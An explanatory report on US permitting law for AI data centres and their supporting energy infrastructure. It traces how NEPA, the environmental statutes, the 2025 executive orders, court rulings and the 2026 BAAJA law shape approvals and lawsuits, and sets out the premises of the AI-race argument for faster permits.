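# Does an AI race justify faster permits, and what safeguards are lost?

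## How a power or data centre project gets approved in the United States

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computer servers. Training and running large AI models takes a lot of computing and electricity. American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, about 4.4% of national consumption, and could use between 325 and 580 by 2028, according to *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing that draws on a Department of Energy study. Growth on that scale would probably require new power plants, gas pipelines and power lines as well as new data centres. Developers need approval for all of these from some mix of county, state and federal authorities, a process known as permitting.

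The US government holds that the country is racing China in AI and that approvals take too long. In July 2025 the Trump administration published a plan called "Winning the AI Race". One of its main aims was to build data centres quickly. A major permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), followed on 3 December 2026. Fast-tracking means shortening, narrowing or skipping the reviews, comment periods or court challenges that a project would otherwise face. The race argument is that competition with China is reason enough to do this. Opponents reply that the public learns through these reviews what a project will do to its air, water and land. Whether the race matters that much is a separate question from whether permits are what slows projects down.

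Whether an AI race justifies faster permits and which safeguards are lost depend on what the approvals are. This section describes the law as it stood at the end of 2024, before agencies, the Supreme Court and Congress rewrote much of it.

In a hypothetical project, a developer wants to build a 500-megawatt AI data centre on farmland it owns. The data centre would draw about as much power as 400,000 American homes. The developer also plans a gas-fired power plant beside it, supplied by a new 30-mile pipeline that would be part of an interstate system. A new 60-mile high-voltage line would connect the site to the grid, with a few miles running through a national forest. One corner of the farm is wetland.

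No single office approves all of this. The table's last column covers the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions.

| Part of the project | Approval | Who decides | Federal NEPA review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server halls | Rezoning or special use permit | County board | No |
| Gas plant and backup generators | Clean Air Act construction permit | Usually a state or local air agency | No |
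| Gas plant | Siting certificate, in many states | State siting board or utility regulator | No |
| Fill in the wetland | Clean Water Act permit | Army Corps of Engineers, in most states | Yes, for an individual permit |
| Pipeline | Certificate of public convenience and necessity | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Yes |
| Power line, whole route | Siting approval | State regulator | No |
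| Power line, forest stretch | Right of way | US Forest Service | Yes |
| Grid connection | Interconnection study and agreement | Utility or grid operator | No |

### The county, the state and the grid

Local government matters most for the data centre buildings. Building on farmland usually requires a rezoning or a special use permit. An elected board votes on the request after a public hearing and can refuse it over noise, traffic or water. Some states, including California and New York, have their own environmental review laws that cover state and county decisions. In other states, the board may vote without a formal environmental study.

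The Federal Power Act leaves states to decide where most power plants go, including plants on a data centre's own site. Nuclear plants and privately owned hydropower dams are exceptions because they need a federal licence. In some states, a siting board reviews the whole plant in one proceeding. In others, the utility regulator, often a public utility commission, examines whether customers need the plant that a monopoly utility proposes, because those customers will pay for it. A private plant that sells only to the data centre may never face that examination.

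State regulators also approve power lines, and a line that crosses a state border may need approval from each state, as the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Transmission Permitting Reform* explains. In 2005 Congress gave FERC a backstop power to approve lines that a state had held up, but only inside corridors that the Department of Energy designates. The power has had little effect. *Electricity Transmission* (Lawson and Vann, 2023) reports that one appeals court held in 2009 that FERC could not use it where a state had refused outright, another threw out the first corridors in 2011, and Congress amended the law in 2021 to cover refusals. At the end of 2025 the department had still not finalised a corridor, so a state's refusal of the invented line would have stood.

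The next step is interconnection, the study and grid work required before a power plant or large user can connect to the grid. Engineers model how the new plant or load would affect existing lines and transformers, and list the upgrades needed to keep the system reliable. FERC's rules require this study for plants that join the transmission grid, and developers typically cannot start building the plant until the grid operator finishes it. The local utility handles interconnection for an on-site plant under state or local rules. There was no standard federal procedure for connecting a data centre as a customer. A site of several hundred megawatts would normally connect to the high-voltage network, and the network's owner would study it. Interconnection studies do not cover environmental harm, but a developer cannot get grid power without a connection, whatever permits it holds.

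### Laws under which an agency can say no

Lawyers distinguish substantive laws, which let an agency refuse a project or limit what it does, from procedural laws, which set the steps an agency must take before deciding. People in permitting debates often blur the two.

The Clean Air Act imposes substantive requirements, and it matters most for the gas plant. Its New Source Review programme requires owners to obtain permits that limit emissions before they begin construction, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Fact Sheet* (2015). In an area that meets national air standards, the owner of a large new source must install the "best available control technology", analyse the source's effect on air quality and other impacts, and allow for public involvement, according to the EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information*. In an area that fails a standard,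 the rules are tighter, and the owner must also secure offsetting emission cuts elsewhere. Smaller sources need only a minor permit under the state's own programme. Once the plant runs, a large source also needs an operating permit, which gathers its obligations into one enforceable document and lasts at most five years.

The Clean Air Act has applied to most data centres only through their backup generators, if at all. Virginia had more than 660 data centres in November 2025 and listed 184 New Source Review permits for them, nearly all for diesel engines that run when the grid fails. A data centre with a gas plant running around the clock pollutes much more.

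If the wetland is federally protected, the developer needs a permit under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act to put dredged or fill material into it. In most states the Army Corps of Engineers issues these permits, and it can refuse one or push the developer to move the building. Stormwater from the construction site and waste water from cooling may also need discharge permits, usually from the state. Before a federal agency can license a project that may discharge into protected waters, Section 401 requires the state to certify that the project will comply with water quality rules, or waive its right to do so. This gives states something close to a veto over federal approvals, so a state can block a pipeline that FERC wants to approve. Coastal states have a similar power over projects that conflict with their coastal plans, though the Secretary of Commerce can override them.

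Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must consult government wildlife experts before issuing a permit, and it may not issue the permit if the project would probably jeopardise a protected species. The act also applies to private land, and a developer that kills or harms a protected animal without authorisation breaks the law even if no federal agency is involved in the project.

Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act requires a federal agency to consider how a project would affect historic places, and to consult state preservation officers and affected tribes. The agency may then approve the project even if it would destroy one of those places. According to *Permitting the AI Buildout*, a client note from the law firm Holland & Hart, this duty applies to data centres with some federal connection. NEPA also applies only to projects with a federal connection.

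### NEPA and the federal nexus

NEPA, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, is the best-known procedural law in permitting and the one that reformers attack most. Agencies must examine the environmental effects of a proposed action, consider alternatives and publish what they find, but they need not choose the least harmful option. The Supreme Court wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). The Forest Service could therefore approve the power line even after finding that it would badly damage the forest, provided it had done the review properly and published the result.

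The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) binds only federal agencies. A private project comes under it through a federal permit, federal land or federal money, a link called the federal nexus. Amendments in 2023 tightened the test. The action must now be "subject to substantial Federal control and responsibility", which excludes projects that have only minimal federal funding or involvement and whose outcome the agency cannot control.

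The federal nexus test applies separately to each part of the invented project. The county's vote on the server halls is not a federal action, so it triggers no NEPA review. The gas plant's air permit doesn't trigger one either, even though it rests on a federal statute. A state agency normally issues that permit, and even when the EPA does, the U.S. Code's *Protection of public health and environment* section provides that no action under the Clean Air Act counts as a major federal action for NEPA's purposes. If the developer redraws the site plan to avoid the wetland, the project may have no federal nexus at all. If the developer fills the wetland under an individual permit, the Corps must do a NEPA review, but its own rules generally limit that review to the parts of a project over which it has enough control, so the server halls could well be built without being reviewed.

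The pipeline and the power line cannot avoid NEPA so easily. FERC must approve the pipeline because it is part of the interstate system. State regulators would have decided if the gas had come from a pipeline wholly inside the state, as Amazon proposed for fuel cells at a data centre in Columbus, Ohio. The power line needs Forest Service permission because it crosses a few miles of national forest, which a different route might have avoided.

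The pipeline's review can also cover emissions from the gas plant it supplies. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled on Sabal Trail, a gas pipeline in Florida. The customers' use of the gas was identifiable in that case, and the court told FERC to estimate the carbon emissions from burning it or explain better why it could not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interstate Natural Gas Pipeline Siting* (2022). A plant that needed no NEPA review of its own could therefore have its emissions counted in the pipeline's review, although the Supreme Court has since given agencies wide discretion over how far their reviews extend.

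### Three levels of review

How much study NEPA demands depends on how serious the effects are likely to be.

- **Categorical exclusion.** An agency has decided in advance that a class of actions, such as minor building repairs, normally has no significant effect. It checks for extraordinary circumstances, such as endangered species or wetlands, and if none would make the effects significant it goes ahead without a study.
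- **Environmental assessment.** Where the agency is unsure, it writes a shorter study, generally of up to 75 pages. This ends either in a "finding of no significant impact" or in a decision to do the full study. Sometimes the developer agrees to measures that bring the harm below the line.
- **Environmental impact statement (EIS).** This is the full study, for actions that would foreseeably have a significant effect. Since 2023 the law has generally capped it at 150 pages, or 300 for the most complex cases.

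An estimated 95% or more of actions under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) fall under categorical exclusions, about 4% get an environmental assessment, and 1% or less get an environmental impact statement. Federal agencies carried out 192,707 NEPA reviews for projects funded by the 2009 stimulus law, and 841 of them were impact statements. That small share is a poor guide to how large infrastructure is reviewed, because the total includes so many trivial actions. A major pipeline is the sort of project that gets an impact statement.

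Suppose that FERC decides on an EIS for the pipeline. The steps, as the Council on Environmental Quality's *A Citizen's Guide to NEPA* (2021) describes them (the council is the White House office that oversees NEPA), run in this order:

1. **Notice of intent.** FERC announces in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, that it will prepare a statement. It then invites the public and other agencies to help settle which issues and alternatives to study, a stage called scoping.
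2. **Draft statement.** FERC publishes its analysis of the proposed route, of reasonable alternatives and of "no action", meaning what would happen if it refused the certificate.
3. **Public comment.** Anyone may comment for at least 45 days. FERC also holds public meetings in the area. Comments are not votes, but commenters can supply facts or routes that the agency missed.
4. **Final statement.** FERC answers the comments, either by changing the analysis or by explaining why it has not.
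5. **Record of decision.** After at least 30 more days the agency states what it has decided, which alternatives it considered and what it will require to reduce the harm. For a pipeline this takes the form of a FERC order.

The 45-day and 30-day minimums came from the council's regulations, not from the statute itself, so a later administration could remove them without Congress.

The NEPA review informs FERC's decision, but FERC's power to reject the pipeline comes from the Natural Gas Act. FERC can also approve the pipeline with conditions, such as how deep the pipe must run under a river. If FERC approves it, the developer can take land from unwilling owners through eminent domain, and the approval overrides conflicting state and local siting rules. The hypothetical power line gets neither of these federal advantages. Before building, the pipeline company must still get every other required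 federal approval and any that states issue under federal law.

### Who can sue, and what a court can order

NEPA has no general clause that lets the public sue, so plaintiffs mostly rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows challenges to final decisions by federal agencies. The agency is the defendant, and the developer usually joins on its side. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the decision caused and that a court could remedy. A rancher on the route would qualify, as would an environmental group with a member who hikes in the affected forest, but not a rival company with only money at stake. Courts also generally expect plaintiffs to have raised their objection during the comment period. The default time limit for suing was six years.

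The route for challenging a FERC pipeline approval in court is narrower. Only people who formally joined FERC's proceeding can appeal. They must first ask the commission, within 30 days, to reconsider, and then go straight to a federal appeals court. People who object to the data centre buildings have no federal decision to challenge, and would have to contest the zoning vote or the air permit under state law.

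Judges in a NEPA case do not decide whether the project is a good idea. They decide whether the agency's study was reasonable and reasonably explained. If it was not, three orders matter most to a developer:

- **Remand without vacatur** sends the decision back to the agency for correction while the permit stays in force. Work can continue.
- **Vacatur** cancels the permit. If the permit allowed construction, construction has to stop until the agency issues a new one.
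- **An injunction** directly orders someone to do something or to stop. The plaintiff must show irreparable injury that money could not make good, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour the order. Early in a case a court can grant a preliminary injunction, for which the plaintiff must also show that it will probably win.

Courts ordinarily responded to an agency's error by cancelling the permit, a remedy called vacatur. When deciding whether to make an exception, many courts weighed the seriousness of the error against the disruption that cancelling the permit would cause. In one 2021 case, a court left FERC's approval in place because the commission would probably fix its mistakes and vacatur would have put the project's financing at risk. Courts can also leave a permit in force but bar work on the ground until the agency has finished correcting its error.

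The Dakota Access oil pipeline went through all three. The Army Corps had granted an easement for it to cross under Lake Oahe, a reservoir on the Missouri River, after an environmental assessment but without preparing an EIS. Tribes that depend on the water sued. A district court first remanded without vacatur so the Corps could answer expert criticism of its spill analysis. The answers did not satisfy the judge, who ordered an EIS, vacated the easement and told the company to empty the pipeline within 30 days. He reasoned that NEPA "loses its bite" if construction can go ahead before the environmental effects are studied.

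In January 2021 the D.C. Circuit (2021), the appeals court that hears many of these cases, upheld the order for an EIS and the vacatur of the easement but reversed the order to shut down the pipeline. The judges held that ordering the pipeline emptied amounted to an injunction, and that the lower court had not made the findings an injunction requires. They added that vacating a construction permit naturally ends construction, but this easement covered a pipeline already in use, so the Corps had to decide what to do about a pipe on federal land without permission. While the appeal was pending, the tribes had asked the lower court for an injunction. In May 2021 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2021) refused because the tribes had not shown that irreparable harm was likely, and the oil kept flowing.

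## What has been fast-tracked since 2025

On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 to get large AI data centres built quickly on federal land. An executive order can direct how federal agencies use their existing powers, but it cannot waive a statute, so NEPA, the Clean Air Act and other statutes still applied to every site.

### Two executive orders

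Biden offered AI data centre developers faster permits if they met certain conditions. The Defense and Energy Departments each had to find at least three sites to lease to private companies, which would pay for whatever they built. The companies also had to add enough new clean power to meet the data centre's planned demand. Nuclear, geothermal, wind and solar counted, as did gas plants that captured their carbon. Companies had to protect the site and its supply chain, and cooperate with government testing of their AI models for national security risks. In return, agencies would put these projects at the front of the permitting queue and study the common environmental effects of AI data centres in one broad review that later reviews could reuse. Biden wanted the data centres fully operating by the end of 2027.

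The Trump administration kept the idea of using federal land. The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in April 2025 and in July chose four, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. On 23 July Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which revoked Biden's order, including its conditions on clean power and model testing.

Trump's order also covers projects on private land. It defines a data centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. Such a project qualifies for faster treatment if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, or if it protects national security. The secretaries of defense, the interior, commerce and energy can also select projects that meet none of those tests. The order covers supporting infrastructure too, including power lines, gas pipelines, chip factories, and equipment for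 gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants, but it does not list wind or solar.

For these projects Trump ordered changes under several laws:

- **NEPA.** Agencies had ten days to list existing categorical exclusions that could help, and were to work with the Council on Environmental Quality on new ones. Federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost would be presumed too small to give the government control, which keeps many subsidised projects outside NEPA.
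- **Wetlands.** The Army Corps had to consider a nationwide permit for data centres. A nationwide permit approves a whole class of small wetland fills in advance, so a developer who meets its terms needs no individual permit.
- **Species.** Agencies were to consult wildlife experts once about common construction work over the next ten years, instead of project by project.
- **Air and contaminated land.** The EPA was to rewrite rules that slow these projects, including the air permit rules that matter most for on-site gas turbines, and to identify polluted sites that developers could reuse.

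The Permitting Council is a federal body that coordinates approvals for large projects. Its notice from the October 2025 government shutdown, *Supporting Permitting Efforts During a Lapse in Appropriations* (2025), included projects under Executive Order 14318 among those its staff would expedite during the shutdown. Those staff work on FAST-41, a programme created in 2015 that gives large projects a published timetable.

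The 500-megawatt project in the previous section would easily qualify. Its developer would get help with the wetland, the pipeline and the stretch of power line through the forest, but not with the county's vote on the server halls, because the president has no authority over zoning.

Building a data centre on federal land avoids county approval but triggers review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reports that an Interior Department appeals board paused the approval of the first data centre on federal land. Officials had relied on a review written for a solar plant, and the board thought environmental groups would probably show that this broke the law.

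### The Supreme Court and the end of the common rulebook

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, approved it after producing an EIS of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit still threw out the approval, partly because the board had not fully examined the extra drilling and refining the railway would lead to. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 29 May 2025. All eight participating justices agreed on the result, though three gave narrower reasons.

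The majority told judges to give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of an EIS. An agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, such as new oil wells that it does not regulate. The majority also said that a weak EIS does not automatically justify canceling an approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a better study.

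The majority's ruling left room for reviews to cover effects of the project itself that appear later or elsewhere, such as polluted runoff that harms fish many miles downstream. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo by an environmental lawyer who opposed that bill, Bookbinder (2026) goes too far in reading the ruling as ending the study of "indirect effects" altogether. But the ruling undercuts the Sabal Trail decision, under which a pipeline's review could cover emissions from the power plants it supplied. In the hypothetical project, FERC would now have a strong defence if it left the gas plant out of the pipeline's EIS. FERC has since changed one of its environmental analysis requirements, citing the ruling, according to *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026).

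At about the same time, the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the government-wide NEPA regulations, which it had issued in 1978 and agencies had treated as binding since. Trump had told the council to propose the withdrawal on his first day back in office. Its interim rule took effect in April 2025, and it made the withdrawal final in January 2026. An appeals court panel in November 2024 and a federal judge in North Dakota in February 2025 had already concluded that the council had no power to issue binding rules.

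NEPA remained in force, including the page limits and deadlines that Congress added in 2023, but agencies no longer share a common procedure. The 45-day comment period on a draft EIS and the 30-day wait before a decision no longer bind every agency. The statute still required an agency to ask for comments when it announced an EIS, but it did not clearly require a draft for the public to comment on.

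Agencies have been writing their own procedures to fill the gap. The EPA has proposed a self-contained set, which the environmental consultancy ESA's *Permitting Policy Tracker* describes as close to what other agencies have proposed or adopted. The Interior Department went further, with emergency procedures that shorten some energy reviews to a few weeks. *What project sponsors need to know about NEPA implementation* (2026), by the consultancy ICF, notes that the government was cutting staff and spending over the same period. Shorter procedures may not speed up reviews if fewer people are available to do them.

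### How BAAJA passed

By the autumn of 2026, agencies had wide discretion over NEPA reviews and courts had been told to defer to them. In *What's Left of NEPA?*, Farber (2026) found it remarkable that reformers still treated weakening the law as a top priority. On 30 September, Republican senators Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse introduced BAAJA. A statute would last until Congress repealed it, even if the next president changed the executive orders and agency procedures.

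The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, shortly after midterm elections that went badly for Republicans. MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reports that fifteen Democrats, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, voted for it and two Republicans voted against. Oregon's two Democratic senators had held up the vote while they sought amendments, including a ban on data centres on public lands. The House accepted the Senate's text unchanged on 1 December, by 249 to 176, and Trump signed it two days later. The law is numbered H.R. 2347 because the Senate passed it by amending an unrelated tax bill on damages for survivors of sexual abuse.

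Whitehouse wanted the deal to bring more renewable energy, which Trump has little wish to support, according to *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026). The Trump administration expects $1.5 trillion in new energy investment, but it is promoting its own law, and the law's effect will partly depend on which projects the administration approves.

Much of the published analysis covers the bill as introduced, but the text changed before it was signed. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), a section-by-section summary dated 5 November, covers the earlier version. Two days later the sponsors released a substitute. The contents list in the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) includes a title on nuclear licensing and another on wildfires and polluted land, neither of which is in the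 Congressional Research Service's list. The sponsors also withdrew most of their planned changes to historic preservation procedure. The core of the NEPA litigation rules survived. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), a trade publication's account of the law as signed, describes the same time limit and restrictions on courts that Bookbinder found in the original bill.

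### Fewer and narrower NEPA reviews

Courts have long held that NEPA does not require any particular outcome, and BAAJA writes that view into the statute. BAAJA's bigger changes affect when an agency must do an environmental study.

As introduced, the bill lengthened the list of things that do not count as a "major federal action", the phrase in NEPA that triggers review. It also let agencies combine categorical exclusions. For example, a power line might need a new access road, towers and a substation. Each part might fit an exclusion even though no single exclusion covers the whole line. Under the bill, the agency could combine the exclusions and approve the line without a study. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that an agency may not combine overlapping exclusions that depend on size, acreage or cost. Without that limit, a developer could get a large project approved as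 several small ones.

An agency could also skip its own study if a state, a tribe or another federal process had already done a "functionally equivalent" review. Bookbinder objects that the bill set no standard for the quality of the substitute. The word "equivalent" implies some standard, but courts would have to decide how demanding it is. A project sponsor could also ask for a full EIS in place of an environmental assessment, which removes the risk that a court later finds the shorter study inadequate and orders the longer one, as happened with Dakota Access.

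Critics also object to a clause saying that no agency "shall be required" to consider research that becomes public after it has announced a review. Bookbinder (2026), in *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, a second memo on the November text, says this instructs agencies to ignore science. The wording he quotes leaves the choice to the agency, which could use a new study of turbine pollution or legally disregard it.

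Under the first version of the bill, if an agency missed a deadline, senior career staff responsible for the review would have to spend at least half their working week fixing the delay, and the head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the delay was fixed. Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their NEPA procedures to fit the new law.

BAAJA does strengthen one safeguard. It codifies public comment, according to *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the law. With the council's regulations no longer in force, commenters would otherwise have had no basis in statute. They need one because the right to sue now depends on having commented.

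### Lawsuits under NEPA

| | Before BAAJA | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Six years by default | 150 days |
| Where a case starts | Usually a federal district court | The appeals court for the project's region |
| Who can sue | Anyone with a concrete injury, on an issue that somebody raised in comments | Only people who commented, on issues they raised themselves, and who allege direct harm |
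| Order if the review is flawed | Often vacatur | Remand only, and the permit stays in force |
| Preliminary injunction | Possible for a NEPA violation | Not for a NEPA violation alone |

The old time limit for suing was six years, under 28 U.S.C. 2401(a), the general deadline for suing the federal government, which Bookbinder cites. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) incorrectly gives it as five. Inside Climate News' *SPEED Act Passes in House Despite Changes That Threaten Clean Power Projects* also gives six years for energy permits, and two for transport projects. The SPEED Act was a narrower bill that the House had passed a year earlier, with the same 150-day limit.

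Even Bookbinder, who wants NEPA lawsuits to remain possible, does not much mind the new deadline. People who have followed a review know within 150 days whether they want to sue, he writes, and they usually try to file quickly anyway. They also need only a one-page petition to begin, because the case starts in an appeals court. The change is even smaller for the hypothetical pipeline, since challenges to FERC approvals already had a tighter timetable.

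The deadline could hurt people who did not follow the review. Joule Post reports that it applies to any suit filed on or after 3 December 2026. On that reading, an unchallenged approval from early 2026 could no longer be challenged under NEPA from the day Trump signed. The rule on commenting is less harsh because it covers only projects whose comment period falls after that date.

The commenting rule is a bigger change than the deadline. Previously, if one neighbour's comment raised a problem with groundwater, another neighbour could sue over it, because the agency had had a chance to answer. Now only the neighbour who commented can sue. Bookbinder compares this with similar rules in the Federal Power Act and the Natural Gas Act, which he says have caused problems for plaintiffs for years. The rule puts residents who learn about a project late at a disadvantage to well-funded groups, which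 can protect themselves by commenting on everything.

Congress did not define "direct harm," so its meaning is still unclear. A rancher on a pipeline's route would surely still qualify, but an environmental group that bases its claim on a member's hikes might not.

Under the new limits on remedies, the judge in the Dakota Access case could not have cancelled the easement. Under BAAJA, a court that finds a NEPA flaw can only send the study back to the agency, and the approval "shall remain in effect" while the agency corrects it. A developer can therefore keep building, and may finish before the corrected study is done.

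Bookbinder calls this an effective repeal. An agency has little reason to write a good study if it knows that a bad one cannot lose the project its permit. He concedes, in a footnote to his first memo, that the change is smaller than it looks, because judges had grown reluctant to cancel permits when the agency would probably reach the same decision again. C2ES Action (2026), a climate advocacy group that backed the bill, commissioned a legal memo from the firm Arnold & Porter. The firm's lawyers argue that, with some exceptions, courts keep their usual powers under the substantive laws, and that agencies will still want a sound NEPA study to defend their permits under those laws.

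That argument is stronger for some approvals than for others. If the Army Corps lets a developer fill a wetland in breach of the Clean Water Act, there is a substantive law to enforce, though BAAJA limits the remedy there too. But if the Forest Service lets a power line cross a forest without considering a better route, NEPA may be the only law it has broken, and the line can still be built even if an objector wins in court.

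Starting a permit challenge in an appeals court skips a stage of litigation, but the lawyers in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* caution that it may not produce faster results.

### Permits that later administrations cannot easily withdraw

Section 1401 bars federal agencies from taking new action to revoke, suspend, reopen or materially change a federal permit in effect on or after 6 November 2026, if the action would stop a project from being built or running at normal capacity.

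The clause addresses a real problem. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered work to stop on offshore wind farms that already had their permits, which showed investors in any industry that the same might happen to them. The Institute for Progress describes the aim as protection from "political abuse". But the clause also covers gas pipelines and every other kind of project, so a permit that the Trump administration grants for a data centre's pipeline would be just as hard for its successor to withdraw.

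Opponents considered this the worst part of the bill. Bookbinder argues that it shields projects from later changes in federal law, because an agency that acts and then fails to prove an exception applies could owe billions of dollars. The *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), by the environmental litigation group Earthjustice, predates the November changes and found no exception for a permit that an earlier administration had issued unlawfully. Seventeen state attorneys general raised a similar worry in a letter to the Senate on 9 November.

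Arnold & Porter's lawyers think these fears are overstated. The text exempts court orders and any action "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation". They think the second exemption covers new rules that apply to everyone, such as a tighter pollution standard. They also think the ban does not apply to routine inspections or most penalties.

Almost every permit withdrawal is made under some law, so if courts read the exemption broadly, section 1401 protects very little, and judges tend to avoid readings that make a statute pointless. If they read it narrowly, a permit issued in error becomes permanent unless somebody sues in time, which for NEPA errors now means within 150 days. It is also unclear what happens if a court sends back a flawed study and the agency then finds serious harm it had missed. Bookbinder presumes that the agency could not then change the permit in any substantive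 way, but courts will probably have to decide.

### Water, species and historic places

BAAJA makes it harder for states to block projects under Section 401 of the Clean Water Act. A state that refuses to certify a project must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that no reasonable condition would let it meet water quality standards. Normally, courts presume that an agency decided properly unless the objector proves otherwise. The new burden applies only to refusals, so a downstream town challenging an approval still has to prove the state wrong. Arnold & Porter's lawyers call the higher standard "likely meaningful" but think a state with a well-documented case can meet it.

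Accounts differ on whether pipelines and power lines still need state water quality certification. Bookbinder wrote that the November substitute exempted them, apart from minor discharges at places such as compressor stations. Joule Post reports that under the signed law states must decide on specified gas and transmission projects within nine months, which implies that certification continues. Both could be right if states still certify these projects but can consider only discharges, not the damage from digging through streams. Arnold & Porter's lawyers read the states' powers more broadly, because the definition of water quality requirements includes the uses a state has assigned to a river, such as fishing. *What BAAJA Would Do to Clean Water Act Section 401* (2026), a Legal Planet post by an opponent, called the changes a needless axe to a key protection for streams and rivers.

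BAAJA also extends the life of discharge permits and nationwide wetland permits from five years to ten. According to Bookbinder, it writes the nationwide permit for oil and gas pipelines into law and narrows the harms that the Army Corps must consider when it drafts such permits. He adds that, in a suit over a wetland permit, a court can order the Corps to fix a defect only if the defect presents an "imminent and substantial danger" to health or the environment. The hypothetical developer could now fill its corner of wetland under a defective permit, unless the harm reached that level.

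Consultation with wildlife experts under the Endangered Species Act now has shorter deadlines, tied to those for NEPA. The Interior Department may also hand the federal experts' role to a state. Bookbinder calls this a repeal in any state that does not believe in protecting species. He is predicting how states would behave, and whether he is right depends on which states apply and what Interior requires of them. But he reports that Interior can approve a state based on a "future" capability to do the work, which is a low standard.

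For historic places, the law lets an agency override objections from state and tribal preservation officers if "other considerations" outweigh preservation. Agencies already made the final decision, but states and tribes lose leverage because courts will presume under the new law that they cannot review an override.

### Power lines and data centre bills

Some of the law's fiercest critics like its grid provisions, which are meant to get more transmission lines built between regions and connect new power plants faster. Earthjustice calls them "very positive", and Bookbinder accepts that they significantly improve federal policy. The Senate substitute also prohibits the right of first refusal, a rule that shuts out competitors by giving the existing utility first claim on building new lines in its area.

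Supporters argue that these lines will carry enough clean power to justify the rest of the bill. Bookbinder cites modelling that the sponsors rely on, by the research firm Rhodium Group. In the middle case, the bill cuts the power sector's annual greenhouse gas emissions by 3% in 2040. He says the modelling leaves out the bill's protection for existing permits, which would also keep fossil fuel projects running.

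Data centres became the main public argument over the bill. Within hours of its release, opponents planned to link it to data centres, according to *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), an analysis by the news site Heatmap. They were a good target, since 71% of Americans in Heatmap's polling would now oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. Supporters replied that the bill made data centres cover their own costs, and some claimed that it would not help data centres at all.

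Heatmap rejects both accounts. Data centres benefit when pipelines, power lines and wetland fills become easier to approve, even though the Senate substitute does not cover zoning or air permits for gas plants. When a utility builds a substation or a line for a large customer, it can spread part of the cost over everyone's bills. The Institute for Progress says BAAJA places a new obligation on data centres to pay every cost they create. The substitute also provides for collecting data on the demand from large computing sites, and for a programme to help communities that host data centres.

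How much protection households get will depend on the rules that follow. FERC regulates transmission and wholesale power, but states set household rates, so a federal duty to pay may not cover every cost.

### The Protect American AI Act

A separate House bill, the Protect American AI Act (H.R. 8037), would stop courts from cancelling data centre permits. It had not become law by December 2026 and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the term ends on 3 January 2027. BAAJA already does much of what the bill would do, since courts can no longer cancel a permit for a flaw in a NEPA review. The bill would matter mainly where a court finds that a permit breaks another law, such as the Clean Water Act.

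## Four answers to whether the race justifies faster permits

The people who backed these changes had different reasons, and their opponents also disagree with one another. The Trump administration holds that the race with China requires speed. Many advocates of permitting reform want faster approvals whether or not there is a race. Some environmental groups see the race as an excuse for removing protections. Supporters of a pause think the country would be better off building data centres more slowly. These positions overlap. A senator can believe in the race and also want reform regardless of it, and many of BAAJA's opponents want a bigger grid.

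### The race requires speed

The race argument needs four premises:

1. Leadership in AI will decide which countries are secure and prosperous.
2. A country cannot lead in AI without a great deal of computing power at home.
3. Permitting holds back the data centres and power plants that would supply it.
4. Having them sooner is worth more than the protections given up.

Rejecting any one of these is enough to reject the conclusion.

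The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The White House predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. That passage appears in a 2025 commentary, also titled *America's AI Action Plan*, by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The White House compares the contest to the space race, which had one winner.

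Interior Secretary Doug Burgum went further at an AI summit, naming two existential threats: an Iranian nuclear weapon and losing "the A.I. arms race". He said climate change was not one. The quotation comes from *Trump's Plan to Sabotage America's AI Race*, a press release by Climate Power, an advocacy group that opposes the administration's energy policy.

Which version is true matters a lot. If losing the race threatened the country's survival, almost any environmental harm would be worth accepting, and the fourth premise would need little separate defence. Trump made a milder case in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which places AI data centres among plans to lead in technologies "essential to national security, economic prosperity, and scientific leadership". These benefits may be very large, but the government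 would still have to weigh them against the harms.

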